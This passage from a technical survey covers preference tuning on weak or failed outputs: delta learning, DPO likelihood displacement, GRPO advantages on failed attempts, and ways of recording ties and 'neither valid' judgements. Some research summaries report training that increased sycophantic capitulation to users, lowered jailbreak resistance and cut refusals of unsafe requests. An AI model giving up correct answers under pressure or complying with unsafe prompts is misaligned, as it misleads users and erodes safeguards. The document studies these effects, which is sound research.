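Biographies and shortest paths started with much lower scores and improved the most. On shortest paths, the best wrong-over-wrong version did slightly better than training with correct answers. But the test sets were small, with about 60 people to write about and about 40 networks. The 2.7% figure also understates the starting point for biographies, since sources supported 53% of the facts in the biographies that counted as wrong. This share rose to 69% in the best version, though a model can raise it by leaving out facts it is unsure of as well as by learning more.

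Other tasks where the model started with low scores improved less or not at all. On SciBench, a set of college-level science problems, Llama got 10.5% right before training and between 6.8% and 10.8% afterwards. The versions trained on shortest paths were also tested on a different graph problem, finding the maximum flow through a network. Their wrong answers came much closer to the truth, with an average score that rose from 0.11 to 0.30 on a scale where 1 is correct, but the share of correct answers rose only from 6.9% to 8.1%.

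More accurate rankings didn't reliably lead to more correct answers. Accuracy rose by 4.1 to 4.9 points when the researchers ranked the pairs with the wrongness measure itself, and by 6.0 to 7.0 points when they used the pairs with the widest gaps according to GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o misranked about three pairs in ten. One possible reason is that the measure also produces pairs with tiny differences, from which the model can learn little. The training method mattered more. On the shortest-path task, the researchers tried four alternatives to DPO without adjusting their settings, and each either collapsed in most runs or made the model worse.

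### The delta learning hypothesis

In these experiments the model learned from failures at the task. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, asked a broader question, which is whether a model can learn from any pair of answers that are no better than its own. "Delta" is their word for the quality gap between the chosen and the rejected answer. Their hypothesis is that there are natural pairs that meet two conditions:

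1. The chosen answer is better than the rejected one but no better than what the model can already produce, so imitating it makes the model worse or at best doesn't help.
2. Preference tuning on the pair makes the model better than the chosen answer.

To test this in a setting they could fully control, Geng and colleagues defined quality as the number of bold headings in an answer. Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote 5.9 headings per answer. They trained copies of it in different ways and counted again:

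| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate answers with nine headings | 24.6 |
| Imitate answers with three headings | 4.4 |
| Imitate answers with two headings | 2.9 |
| Prefer three headings to two | 81.1 |
| Prefer two headings to three | 1.1 |
| Prefer one answer with three headings to another with three | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate responses with three headings reduced the number of headings it wrote, while training it to prefer three headings to two raised that number almost fourteenfold. Reversing the preference lowered it, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it about the same, so the increase came from preferring the response with more headings, not from preference tuning in general.

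Like the robot that ran past its target, the model went past three headings because nothing in DPO's loss marks three as enough. It learned that more headings are better and ended up turning nearly every word into one. This was a huge success by the experiment's definition, but a failure for anyone who wanted a readable answer.

A second experiment used real differences in quality. Llama 3.1 8B and a smaller 3B model from the same family answered the same 50,000 prompts, and the researchers trained the 8B model to prefer its own answers to the smaller model's. Its average score on eight standard tests rose only slightly, from 63.9 to 64.3, but the training data contained no answers better than it could already write. Training it to imitate its own answers instead lowered the score to 62.7, and training it to prefer the smaller model's answers lowered it to 63.2.

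### Matching a model trained on stronger answers

The gains were larger when both answers came from other models. Tülu 3 is an openly documented language model with 8 billion parameters. Its developers collected answers from many models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, and had GPT-4o choose between them, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues started from the same partly trained model and used the same prompts, but they took every preferred answer from one small model and every rejected answer from an even smaller one, without judging the individual answers.

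| Source of the pairs | Average score of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Tülu's average score after training |
|---|---|---|
| No preference tuning | | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's original pairs | | 63.0 |

Training on the best weak pairs matched training on the original ones across eleven tests. When GPT-4o relabeled the weak pairs, it agreed with the size rule 80.5% of the time, and training on its labels gave a similar score of 62.9. The same method raised a second model, OLMo 2 7B, from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for that model's own preference data.

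More than a third of the improvement from 57.2 to 63.4 came from AlpacaEval 2, on which an AI judge compares models' responses to instructions. That score rose from 12.2 to 36.1. Competition mathematics improved by 11.4 points, while general reasoning barely changed. The teacher, Qwen 3B, was already much stronger than Tülu at mathematics, scoring 63.1 on the competition problems compared with Tülu's 31.2 before training.

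Training with Qwen 1.5B's answers gives cleaner evidence that a model can outdo the answers it learns from. Qwen 1.5B solved 66.2% of a set of school-level word problems, and Tülu solved 76.0%. After learning to prefer Qwen 1.5B's answers to the 0.5B model's, Tülu solved 79.8%. Tülu also got slightly better at following precise instructions, where Qwen 1.5B was 27 points behind it.

These results don't show that a failing model can improve in the same way. Tülu was about as strong as its best teacher and stronger than the others, and the chosen answers were decent. GPT-4o rated the ones from Qwen 3B 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.44 for the chosen answers in the original data. The preferences were also based on model size rather than human judgement. Size predicts quality well across thousands of ordinary prompts, but it may be a poor guide to which of two failed proofs is closer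 to correct.

### How wide must the gap be, and how good the better answer?

Geng and colleagues made 21 sets of preference pairs, one for each pairing of seven Qwen models ranging from 0.5B to 72B. GPT-4o scored 10,000 answers from each model on a scale from 1 to 5. Tülu's performance after training rose with the average score gap between the chosen and rejected answers until the gap reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Both the original Tülu 3 data and the pairs from Qwen 3B and 1.5B had wider gaps than this, which helps explain why they worked equally well.

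The quality of the chosen answers mattered until they were about as good as those of Tülu, the model being trained, after which better ones added little. Answers from Qwen 1.5B, the weakest model to supply chosen answers, produced a smaller gain than the quality gap between them and the rejected answers predicted. Imitation, by contrast, helped only when the answers came from a stronger model, and it helped more the stronger that model was. Even so, imitating the 72B model's answers helped Tülu less than preferring the 3B model's answers to weaker ones. Tülu had already learned by imitating strong answers, which probably left less for further imitation to add.

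Since even Qwen 1.5B is a reasonably capable model, the tests don't reveal how bad the chosen answers can be before the gains disappear.

Two of the 21 sets made Tülu worse. Both paired chosen answers from the 72B model with rejected answers from the 14B or 32B model. During this training, both the chosen and the rejected answers became less likely, which DPO's loss allows. Geng and colleagues suspect that Tülu was unlearning good behaviour, because even the rejected answers were much better than its own. A developer with a weak model could have the same problem when using pairs from much stronger models.

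### Why a gap between two weak teachers can help

The idea that a strong model can learn from a weaker one is older than delta learning. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied whether a strong model trained on a weak model's labels can outperform the weak model. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* that each label in that approach judges one item, so the weak model's systematic errors go straight into the training data. If the strong model instead trains on pairs of weak answers, a mistake that both weak models make appears in both the chosen and the rejected answer, so training neither rewards nor penalises it.

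Geng and colleagues proved a version of this for logistic regression, a simple method for sorting points into two classes. Each model is a direction in a space with *d* dimensions, and it labels a point according to which side of a boundary at right angles to that direction the point falls on. One direction, θ\*, labels everything correctly. If α is the cosine of the angle between a model's direction and θ\*, then

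$$\text{accuracy} = 1-\frac{\arccos \alpha}{\pi}.$$

A student model learns to prefer the labels of a better teacher to those of a worse one, where the teachers' directions are the unit vectors $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ respectively. When the teachers give a point the same label, the two updates to the student cancel, so it learns only from points on which they disagree. Averaged over many points, the updates move the student in the direction $\theta_c-\theta_r$. The component of this movement along $\theta^*$ is $\alpha_c-\alpha_r$, which is positive whenever the first teacher is more accurate than the second, even if both are poor.

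The rest of the movement comes from the teachers' errors, and it does harm if it reinforces errors that the student already makes. Training therefore starts by improving the student if

$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0 \times \text{overlap},$$

where $\alpha_0$ is the student's cosine and the overlap measures how far the teachers' errors line up with the student's. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost at right angles, so the overlap is usually tiny. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs with accuracies of 70% and 60% would improve a student that is already 80% accurate.

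The proof guarantees an improvement, but possibly a very small one. If the overlap is zero, the formulas imply that the 80% student can reach only about 80.2%. If training goes on too long, the student overfits to the teachers' errors, as Geng and colleagues also note, and its accuracy falls towards 57%.

The same formulas predict a limited benefit for a weak student. A student that starts at chance accuracy, 50%, has an $\alpha_0$ of zero, so the harmful term disappears and training always helps at first. But its accuracy can rise only to about 57%, whereas imitating the better teacher would bring it to 70%. Pairs are most useful once the student is more accurate than its teachers, because imitating them would then make it worse. The formulas also describe a far simpler task than writing a proof. With only two classes, a teacher that is wrong 70% of the time is useful because reversing its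 labels makes them 70% accurate, but reversing a wrong proof doesn't produce a correct one.

### Later tests on reasoning

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with mathematical reasoning. They trained Nemotron-8B, which already scored about 71% on mathematics tests, to prefer a 7B model's reasoning to a 3B model's. It improved about as much as when they trained it on correct and incorrect solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. Training it to imitate the 7B model's solutions made it worse.

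They also tested directly whether the correctness of the answers matters. A 4B model attempted 3,500 problems several times, and the researchers made four sets of pairs from its solutions. Preferring right answers to wrong ones raised Nemotron's score to 73.0%, the highest of the four, while pairs of wrong answers gave the lowest, 71.9%. Preferring wrong answers to right ones also improved the model, although Geng and colleagues had found that reversed pairs did harm. The researchers sorted the solutions only by correctness, so in a pair of wrong answers, the preferred one wasn't necessarily better. The gain of less than one point from these pairs may therefore be a general effect of this kind of training.

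Correct final answers are only one sign of good reasoning. Lee, Zhou and colleagues had an AI judge rate each solution on five qualities, such as whether each step follows from the last and whether the arithmetic is right. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the widest gaps in ratings worked at least as well as training on all 16,500. The most consistently useful gaps were in how well the steps followed from one another. Yao and colleagues also found that the widest gaps make the best training data. However, the pairs in Lee, Zhou and colleagues' study came from a 32B and a 3B model, so many of the preferred solutions were probably good.

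Sun and colleagues came closer to training on failures at scale. They trained Qwen3-8B on pairs of solutions from two small models to 7,473 school-level word problems, always preferring the larger model's solution. Pairs from Qwen3 4B and 1.7B raised Qwen3-8B's average on four reasoning tests from 72.5 to 74.7, and pairs from two small DeepSeek-R1 models raised it to 77.2. The researchers checked the final answers and found that both were wrong in most pairs. Only about a fifth of the pairs had one right and one wrong answer, and in the reasoning data the larger model was right in about two-thirds of these. The wrong solutions may still have differed in the quality of their reasoning, but the check didn't measure that.

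A model seems to learn different things from different pairs of small models. Sun and colleagues trained a separate adapter, a small set of extra weights, on pairs from each of three model families and then merged the adapters. The merged model scored 79.3, compared with 74.9 for a model trained on all the pairs at once. Pairs from two families of search agents trained without a real search engine made the model worse, in one case lowering its score on a question-answering test by 1.3 points. The researchers suspect that each search agent had been trained on different simulated material, so the larger and smaller agents differed in ways that had little to do with quality.

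### When the gap teaches the wrong lesson

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found that training a model to prefer a larger model's answers to a smaller model's often fails to improve it. They took the preference data for OLMo 2 1B, in which an AI judge had ranked answers from many models, and replaced the answers with ones from a single larger and a single smaller model. The original data raised the model's average score on four tests by 4.80 points. The replacements lowered it by 0.14 points on average across several pairs of models. They also trained six other models on pairs from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B. Three got worse, and the other three stayed the same or improved much less than with the original data.

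Their explanation is that a model can learn to tell the two writers apart without learning what makes an answer good. Suppose the larger model uses some feature of style, such as bullet points, in a share $p_c$ of its answers, and the smaller model uses it in a share $p_r$. Someone who looked only at that feature could pick the chosen answer with an accuracy of

$$\frac12+\frac12\,|p_c-p_r|.$$

If the feature appears in 80% of one model's answers and 30% of the other's, it predicts the chosen answer with 75% accuracy, and collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't reduce that accuracy. With many models, the feature appears sometimes in the chosen answer and sometimes in the rejected one, so it predicts the choice less accurately.

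The data supports this explanation. Qwen3 4B wrote the longer answer in 82% of its pairs, while the chosen answer was longer in 55% of the original pairs. For one pair of models, a simple classifier that saw only formatting, such as bold text and hash signs, separated the chosen and rejected answers to mathematics problems almost perfectly. Models also learned to rank the size-labelled pairs much more accurately than the judged ones, but training on the size-labelled pairs improved their test scores less.

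As a further check, Curci and colleagues drew answers from nine models, still without a judge. This improved the average result for three of the four models they trained, but the gains remained well below those from the judged data. They didn't remove the style cues directly, so other differences may also have contributed.

Unlike Tülu, the weakest model here, OLMo 2 1B, was far smaller than the models that wrote its chosen answers, which had between 4 and 32 billion parameters. Geng and colleagues had also seen harm when both answers came from much stronger models. The two papers may therefore conflict partly because their students differed in strength, though Curci and colleagues saw poor results with 7B and 8B students too.

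A pair can also pass on unwanted behaviour that appears in neither answer. The Olmo 3 family of models uses pairs in which the larger model's answer is labelled as better, and the developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes gains from preference tuning on top of imitation. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often the 7B version gave up a correct answer when the user objected. The rate was 12% before preference tuning and 35% after training only on pairs from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B. With the labels reversed, it was 0.6%.

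Almost none of the training conversations involved a user correcting the model, and Blank and colleagues found no clear example of the model giving in. But the larger Qwen model gave in 22.5 times as often as the smaller one, and the data evidently contained some trace of that difference throughout. Across 15 pairs of models, the ratio between the two teachers' rates of giving in explained about three-quarters of the variation in the student's rate. Training the student to imitate the chosen answers had less than half the effect of preference tuning.

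Geng and colleagues saw a similar problem with jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. Tülu's average score for resisting them fell from 90.1 to 74.7 after it was trained to prefer Qwen 3B's answers to those of the 1.5B model. The 3B model did better on most tests but was easier to jailbreak, so in this respect the training pairs favored the worse model.

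## When does rewarding the less bad output do harm?

Rewarding the less bad of two outputs does harm if it makes a failure more common without moving the model closer to producing acceptable outputs. A developer can't detect this from comparisons, because they don't record whether either output is acceptable.

### What comparisons leave out

Bradley–Terry scores have an arbitrary zero point. Raters usually compare answers to the same prompt, so a developer could add a different constant to each prompt's scores without changing any predicted choice. Suppose a reward model scores two drafts of a letter at 2 and 1, and two attempts at a proof also at 2 and 1. Scores of −8 and −9 for the proofs would fit the raters' choices equally well, so the developer can't tell from those choices that both letters are fine and both proofs are worthless.

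The same gap appears when attempts are rewarded for beating one another. As *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out, one attempt's gain is then another's loss, so the total reward is the same for a good group as for a hopeless one. Comparisons also don't show how much of a feature is enough, so a model that had learned to prefer three headings to two went on to write 81.

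### Positive advantages for failed attempts

*The Peril of Preference* (Garg and Venkatesh, 2025) describes the training error that results when GRPO uses graded rewards. Suppose a negative reward means failure, and four attempts at a problem earn −1, −1, −1 and −0.6. The average is −0.9, so the last attempt has an advantage of +0.3 before scaling, and training makes it more likely even though it failed. Dividing by the standard deviation raises the advantage to 1.73, the same as a single correct attempt in a group of four would get with pass/fail rewards.

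Noisy rewards add to the problem. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that an unreliable judge can reverse the sign of an advantage, most often for attempts near the group's average. If the judge's errors in the example have a standard deviation of 0.3, each of the three worst attempts has a 35% chance of a positive advantage.

Garg and Venkatesh trained Qwen3-8B to judge which of two programs is correct. In a batch of 512 attempts from early in training, 18% failed but still had positive advantages. In one example, the model rated the incorrect program above the correct one and received a reward of −1. The group's average reward was −1.125, so this wrong verdict had an advantage of +0.125.

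Their remedy is Correctness Relative Policy Optimization (CoRPO), which replaces the group's average with the baseline

$$b=\max(R_{\min},\ \text{group average}),$$

where $R_{\min}$ is the lowest reward that counts as correct. With $R_{\min}$ at 0, the four attempts have advantages of −1, −1, −1 and −0.6. All are negative, but the penalty is smallest for the least bad attempt. Once the group's average passes the threshold, the method works like GRPO and favours the best of the acceptable attempts.

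CoRPO's measured benefits are small. Scores are the share of pairs on which the model reached the right verdict at least once in 16 attempts. On pairs with one correct program, the kind the model had mostly trained on, CoRPO scored 83.2% against GRPO's 87.1% when the correct program came first, and both scored 86.3% when it came second. CoRPO did better when both programs were wrong (56.0% against 50.0%) or both were right (95.8% against 89.6%), but there were only 98 such pairs, so each gain amounts to about three pairs.

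Penalising every failure probably has only a modest effect, partly because it doesn't necessarily make the less bad failures rarer. Probabilities sum to one, so a heavy penalty on one failure pushes up the probability of another with a lighter penalty. In the simplest form of this training, subtracting a fixed baseline from every reward leaves the average update unchanged. If three-quarters of a policy's attempts earn −1 and the rest earn −0.6, the less bad ones become more common on average, whether the baseline is −0.9 or 0.

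The baseline affects where an update on a single group moves probability. GRPO's advantages sum to zero, so an update mostly moves probability between the attempts in the group. When all of CoRPO's advantages are negative, some probability also moves to outputs that the group didn't contain. Those outputs may include a correct answer, but they also include worse failures.

### When partial credit helps

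The argument for rewarding less bad failures is that some learners cannot otherwise start improving. In the driving game Enduro, for example, human raters rewarded progress towards passing a car before the policy could score by passing one.

Garg and Venkatesh's own results offer some evidence that positive rewards for near misses sped up GRPO's early learning. Halfway through training, GRPO reached 87.0% on the hardest program pairs and CoRPO 75.6%. By the end, GRPO had slipped to 81.7% and CoRPO had risen to 80.9%. However, CoRPO also produces smaller advantages and therefore smaller updates, which alone could explain its slower start.

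Whether partial credit helps depends on where the less bad failure leads. Suppose a model attempts a proof either by induction, which succeeds 2% of the time, or by bluffing, which never succeeds. It uses induction in 10% of its attempts, so one attempt in 500 is correct. The rater's preferences between failures can change this a great deal:

| What the rater prefers | Attempts that use induction after training | Correct attempts |
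|---|---|---|
| Failed inductions | 90% | 1 in 56 |
| Polished bluffs | 1% | 1 in 5,000 |

In the first case, a group of ten attempts contains a success 17% of the time, up from 2% before training, so ordinary pass/fail rewards start to work. In the second case, the model has become better at something that doesn't lead to success. A grader could give a failed induction and a polished bluff the same reward of −0.6, so a rule based only on the size of the reward will treat one wrongly. A better test is whether a person can repair the failure with a few changes, or whether further attempts of the same kind ever succeed.

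Partial credit can also outweigh success. *GDEPO* (2026) shows that a correct attempt can have a negative advantage when developers add other rewards to the one for correctness. If a correct answer earns 0.5 and tidiness earns up to 1, a correct but messy proof might score 0.6 while three tidy failures score 0.9 each. The correct proof is then below the group's average of 0.825, so training makes it less likely.

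### When both answers become less likely

DPO's loss can fall while both the chosen and rejected answers become less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls a fall in the probability of the chosen answers "likelihood displacement". *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the probabilities of both chosen and rejected answers dropped sharply on test data too.

Displacement is harmless if the probability goes to answers that are as good as the chosen one. Razin and colleagues found that it can also go to answers with the opposite meaning. They trained small models on single prompts that called for a one-word reply. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" became more likely.

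A simplified example shows how this happens. Suppose the model places words on a line from disagreement to agreement, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. To widen the gap between "No" and "Never", training moves the model's internal state in the direction from "Never" to "No", which is towards agreement. Each word's score then changes in proportion to its position:

| Word | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
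|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | −1 | 85% | 53% |
| Never (rejected) | −2 | 5% | 1% |
| Yes | +1 | 10% | 46% |

"No" is now 46 times as likely as "Never", up from 17 times, so the loss has fallen. But the model outputs "Yes" almost half the time.

Displacement in longer answers tends to be worse when the model represents the chosen and rejected answers similarly. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs meant to teach it to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose two answers were represented most similarly prevented the drop, and worked better than adding a loss term that trains the model to imitate the chosen answer.

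A weak model's failures are often alike, so training on pairs of them may be especially prone to displacement, in which both outputs become less likely. This is dangerous because the pair doesn't determine which outputs become more likely instead.

### Anchoring the chosen answer

Developers can change the loss to control whether the chosen answer becomes more or less likely. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain why the right choice depends on how good the model's answers already are. Suppose the chosen answers score 8 out of 10 and the rejected ones score 6. Making the chosen answers more likely would help a model whose answers usually score 5, but harm one whose answers usually score 9.

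Their two anchored losses use DPO's implicit reward, $r=\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which starts at zero and rises as an answer becomes more likely than it was before training:

$$L_{\text{zero}}=-\sigma(r_c)+\sigma(r_r),\qquad L_{\text{down}}=\sigma(r_c)-\sigma(r_c-r_r).$$

APO-zero raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. APO-down lowers both, but the rejected one more. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested the losses on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with several sets of answers to the same 32,000 prompts. The table shows the average change in score, in percentage points, on a test of difficult questions where the model initially scored 41.45%.

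| Source of the chosen answers | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other models, mostly weaker than Llama | −0.74 | −1.99 | +0.64 |
| Llama itself | +0.56 | +0.02 | +1.60 |
| Llama's answers, revised by GPT-4-turbo | −1.68 | +2.93 | −5.22 |

Lowering the probability of both answers worked best when the chosen answers were mostly worse than the model's own, while raising the probability of the chosen answers worked best when a stronger model had improved them. In a second version of the test, the three methods ranked in the same order in every row of the results.

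The middle row is closest to a weak model learning from its own failures, and its result is less clear. APO-down had the best average over training, but APO-zero produced the best single checkpoint, with a gain of 4.65 points compared with 3.65.

The two remedies can have opposite effects on the same failed output. The best of ten failed proofs is better than the model's usual attempt, so D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' rule would make the model more likely to produce it, while CoRPO would penalise it because it is still a failure. Raters can help apply the first rule by comparing the chosen answer with a fresh one from the model. CoRPO needs a threshold for correctness, which comparisons between the model's outputs can't provide.

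Other methods with "anchored" in their name don't necessarily supply that threshold. *Hallucination Reduction for LLM-Based Audio Understanding via Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) adds a term that discourages the chosen answer's implicit reward from falling below zero. This counters displacement, but it would also keep the reward up for a chosen answer that is a failure. *ADPO* (2025) measures answers against a reference model, and its predictions stay the same if every score in a group changes by the same amount.

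### Which improvement matters more?

Comparisons also leave out how much an improvement matters, even though training often has to trade performance on one prompt against performance on another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, tracked 100 test examples during DPO training, and 27% ended with a higher loss than they started with.

No algorithm can always make the right trade-offs between prompts if it learns only which answer is better on each one. Suppose model A gives a better answer to a medical question and model B writes a better letter. One developer cares more about the medical question and wants A, while another cares more about the letter and wants B. Both agree on which answer is better for each prompt, so they provide identical comparisons. An algorithm that learns only from such comparisons, however many it gets, must choose the same model for both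 developers and will be wrong for one of them.

The theorem assumes that a developer can rank any two models, that the rankings aren't circular, and that a tiny change in a model's behaviour doesn't abruptly reverse a preference. It also assumes independence, meaning that if A is better than B, mixing each with the same third model doesn't change the order. Under these assumptions, a model's value is a sum over prompts. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how often comparisons lead to the wrong model being chosen in practice. It also covers only comparisons of answers to the same prompt. Asking which of two improvements on different prompts matters more would supply some of the missing information.

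The Bradley–Terry formula estimates the strength of a preference from how consistently raters choose one answer over the other. Nearly everyone will prefer the better answer whether it removes a spelling mistake or dangerous medical advice, so both improvements would count as equally large.

Whitfill and Slocum instead asked people how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other. They collected more than 25,000 of these judgements, and raters reported that each took about 6–10% longer than an ordinary comparison. In a modified version of DPO, the gap between the two answers' implicit rewards is trained to match the stated amount *w*:

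$$\left(r_{\text{new}}-r_{\text{old}}-w\right)^2.$$

Willingness to pay provably identifies the best model if the data covers every prompt and pair of answers, and if a dollar is worth the same to a rater however much they have already spent. The amounts must also reflect what people really value, but the raters only stated them and never paid.

The clearest test used two models that differed on three prompts, so people could say which model they preferred overall. Training on stated amounts chose the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO. The two methods chose differently in only 48 cases.

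Whitfill and Slocum also trained a chatbot on simulated preferences. Training on how much better one response was than another produced an average reward 50% higher than training on comparisons that showed only which was better. But the amounts were exact differences in the reward used to score the results, so they contained none of the noise in human judgements.

The gains from real judgements were smaller. Both methods favoured the better answer in about 51% of held-out pairs, barely above chance. When the researchers weighted each pair by the stated amount, the new method reached 56.7% and DPO 52.8%. On a separate test against GPT-4, the new method had a win rate of 5.9% and DPO 3.8%.

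Willingness to pay still doesn't show whether an answer is acceptable. Someone might pay as much to turn a terrible proof into a poor one as to turn a good proof into an excellent one. Whitfill and Slocum show that each prompt has its own arbitrary constant even when the differences in value between answers are known exactly. The constant is the same for every model that answers the prompt, so it doesn't affect the choice between models, but it matters to a developer deciding whether any model is good enough to use.

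### What a tie records

To include ties in the Bradley–Terry model, researchers usually require one output to lead by a margin. With a margin of α, the chance that output *i* wins is

$$P(i\text{ wins})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j-\alpha)}},$$

and the probability left over after both outputs' chances of winning is the chance of a tie. If α is 1.39, raters will call two equally good outputs a tie 60% of the time.

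Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, worked out that the reward model underestimates the gap between outputs if raters must choose a winner and pick at random when they see no difference. When α is 1.39, a true gap of 1 is estimated as 0.66. Modelling ties improved training in their experiments, but language models had labelled the ties, so the benefit with human raters is uncertain.

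*TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2024) builds the same idea into DPO. If two tied answers already have equal implicit rewards, the pair causes no update, whereas standard DPO would still push their rewards apart. As in PEBBLE, though, a tie between two excellent answers has the same effect as a tie between two useless ones.

### When neither answer is valid

A preference between two responses doesn't show whether either is good, so some data collectors ask about this directly. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of more than 40,000 human preferences on tasks such as coding and science. Three to five people judged each pair. They could say that one response was slightly better, better or much better, or that neither response was valid.

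Under the guidelines, raters can choose "neither" only when both responses score 1 or 2 out of 5 for helpfulness and are so bad that choosing a winner is pointless. Raters have no tie option, and they should slightly prefer the shorter response if two seem equal. Without "neither", a choice between two useless answers might therefore reflect only their length.

Wang and colleagues remove a pair if even one person chooses "neither". This keeps arbitrary preferences out of the reward model, but it also discards the other raters' choices, even if they all agreed on a winner. In *PairPref* (2026), a test of how language models use a person's known preferences, two people independently marked which replies were acceptable in 400 situations. Both rejected every reply in 20 situations, and at least one of them did so in 46, so removing situations on a single vote would discard more than twice as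 many as requiring both people to agree.

The one-vote rule would discard many more pairs with a weak model. If each of three raters independently had a 60% chance of rejecting both answers, the rule would remove 94% of the pairs, and the reward model would learn almost nothing about the outputs that the policy actually produces. The rule may be reasonable when capable models supply most of the answers, as they did here, but people can often rank answers they would never accept.

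A developer could instead record the "neither" vote and still ask for a winner, with an option to report no visible difference. The vote would then help fix the missing constant. If τ is the score at which an answer becomes acceptable, the reward model can learn from a "neither" vote by minimising

$$-\log\sigma(\tau-r_1)-\log\sigma(\tau-r_2).$$

With τ set to 0, the two worthless proofs from the earlier example would add 3.44 to the loss if they scored 2 and 1, and almost nothing if they scored −8 and −9. The comparison would still determine which proof ranks higher. But τ depends on what raters find acceptable, and on Chatbot Arena that standard rose over time.

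## What can be done when every attempt scores zero?

The floor effect is most severe in pass/fail training. On a five-point scale, an unusually good failure might still get a 2, but a pass/fail grader gives a proof that breaks down in its last line the same zero as a blank page. If every attempt at a problem scores zero, the attempts give GRPO no training signal.

In this kind of training, a program usually grades each attempt by checking the final answer or running a set of tests, so the lessons for human feedback are indirect. A program can grade millions of attempts, which no team of raters could do. But a person can often tell which of two failed attempts came closer to succeeding, which checking only the final answer doesn't reveal.

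### How often does a group contain both a pass and a fail?

GRPO learns from a problem only if the group of attempts is mixed, with at least one pass and at least one fail. If each of *n* attempts passes independently with probability *p*, they all pass with probability $p^n$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of a mixed group is therefore

$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1-p^n-(1-p)^n.$$

| Success rate per attempt | Mixed groups, 8 attempts | Mixed groups, 16 attempts |
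|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 8% | 15% |
| 5% | 34% | 56% |
| 20% | 83% | 97% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 57% | 81% |

*DRIFT* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to decide which problems are too hard. If a developer accepts that every attempt will fail in a share τ of groups of $n$ attempts, the lowest suitable success rate is $1-\tau^{1/n}$. With eight attempts and τ at 10%, this rate is 25%. By symmetry, problems with a success rate above 75% are too easy.

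Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*, warn that attempts at the same problem tend to fail in similar ways, which makes a pass less likely than the formula predicts. Applying the formula to an average success rate can also give too high an estimate. Suppose a model succeeds on 40% of its attempts at half the problems and never solves the rest. Its average success rate is 20%, for which the formula predicts that 83% of groups of eight attempts will contain both passes and failures, but only 49% will.

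Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Retrospection Distillation*, trained four sizes of the language model Qwen3.5 on programming problems and counted the groups in which every attempt failed. For the weakest model, with 2 billion parameters, this was 98% of groups. For the strongest, it was only 13.4%, but every attempt passed in another 27.9%. GRPO therefore learned nothing from 41% of the strongest model's groups, because a ceiling effect had partly replaced the floor effect.

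### Do all-fail groups hold a model back?

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Train Less, Learn More*, found that models that fail every attempt on a larger share of problems perform worse. They compared a basic version of GRPO with a stronger one at a series of points during training. At each point, they recorded that share and each version's test score as a fraction of the better version's score. The correlation between these two measures was −0.86.

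This correlation doesn't show that all-fail groups cause poor performance. A weaker model fails more problems, so the correlation would be negative even if those groups did no harm. Measurements from successive points in one training run also resemble one another, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent measurements would. A better test is to reduce the share of all-fail groups and see whether the model improves.

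### More attempts on hard problems

Zhang, Han and colleagues went on to try this. Their method, AERO, allows up to 16 attempts per problem but starts with eight. If none passes, the model makes two more at a time until one does or it reaches 16. To reduce computation, AERO also discards many surplus failures before training.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of all-fail problems fell from 33.6% under GRPO to 26.1%, but the average score on held-out mathematics problems rose only from 34.0% to 34.5%, which could easily be chance. A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 46.9% to 48.0%. The main benefit was that training took about half the computation. The method changed several things at once, so this isn't a clean test, but the results give little reason to think that reducing the share of all-fail problems makes a much better model.

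AERO also changes the calculation for groups that never produce a pass. It replaces their average reward of 0 with an estimate of

$$\frac{\text{passes}+1}{\text{attempts}+2},$$

which is 1/18 after 16 failures. Each failure is then slightly below the average and gets a negative advantage. The method typically keeps four of the attempts, chosen at random, and discourages them equally, so the model still doesn't learn which failure was closest to correct. In a separate test, the change raised GRPO's score from 31.8% to 32.2%.

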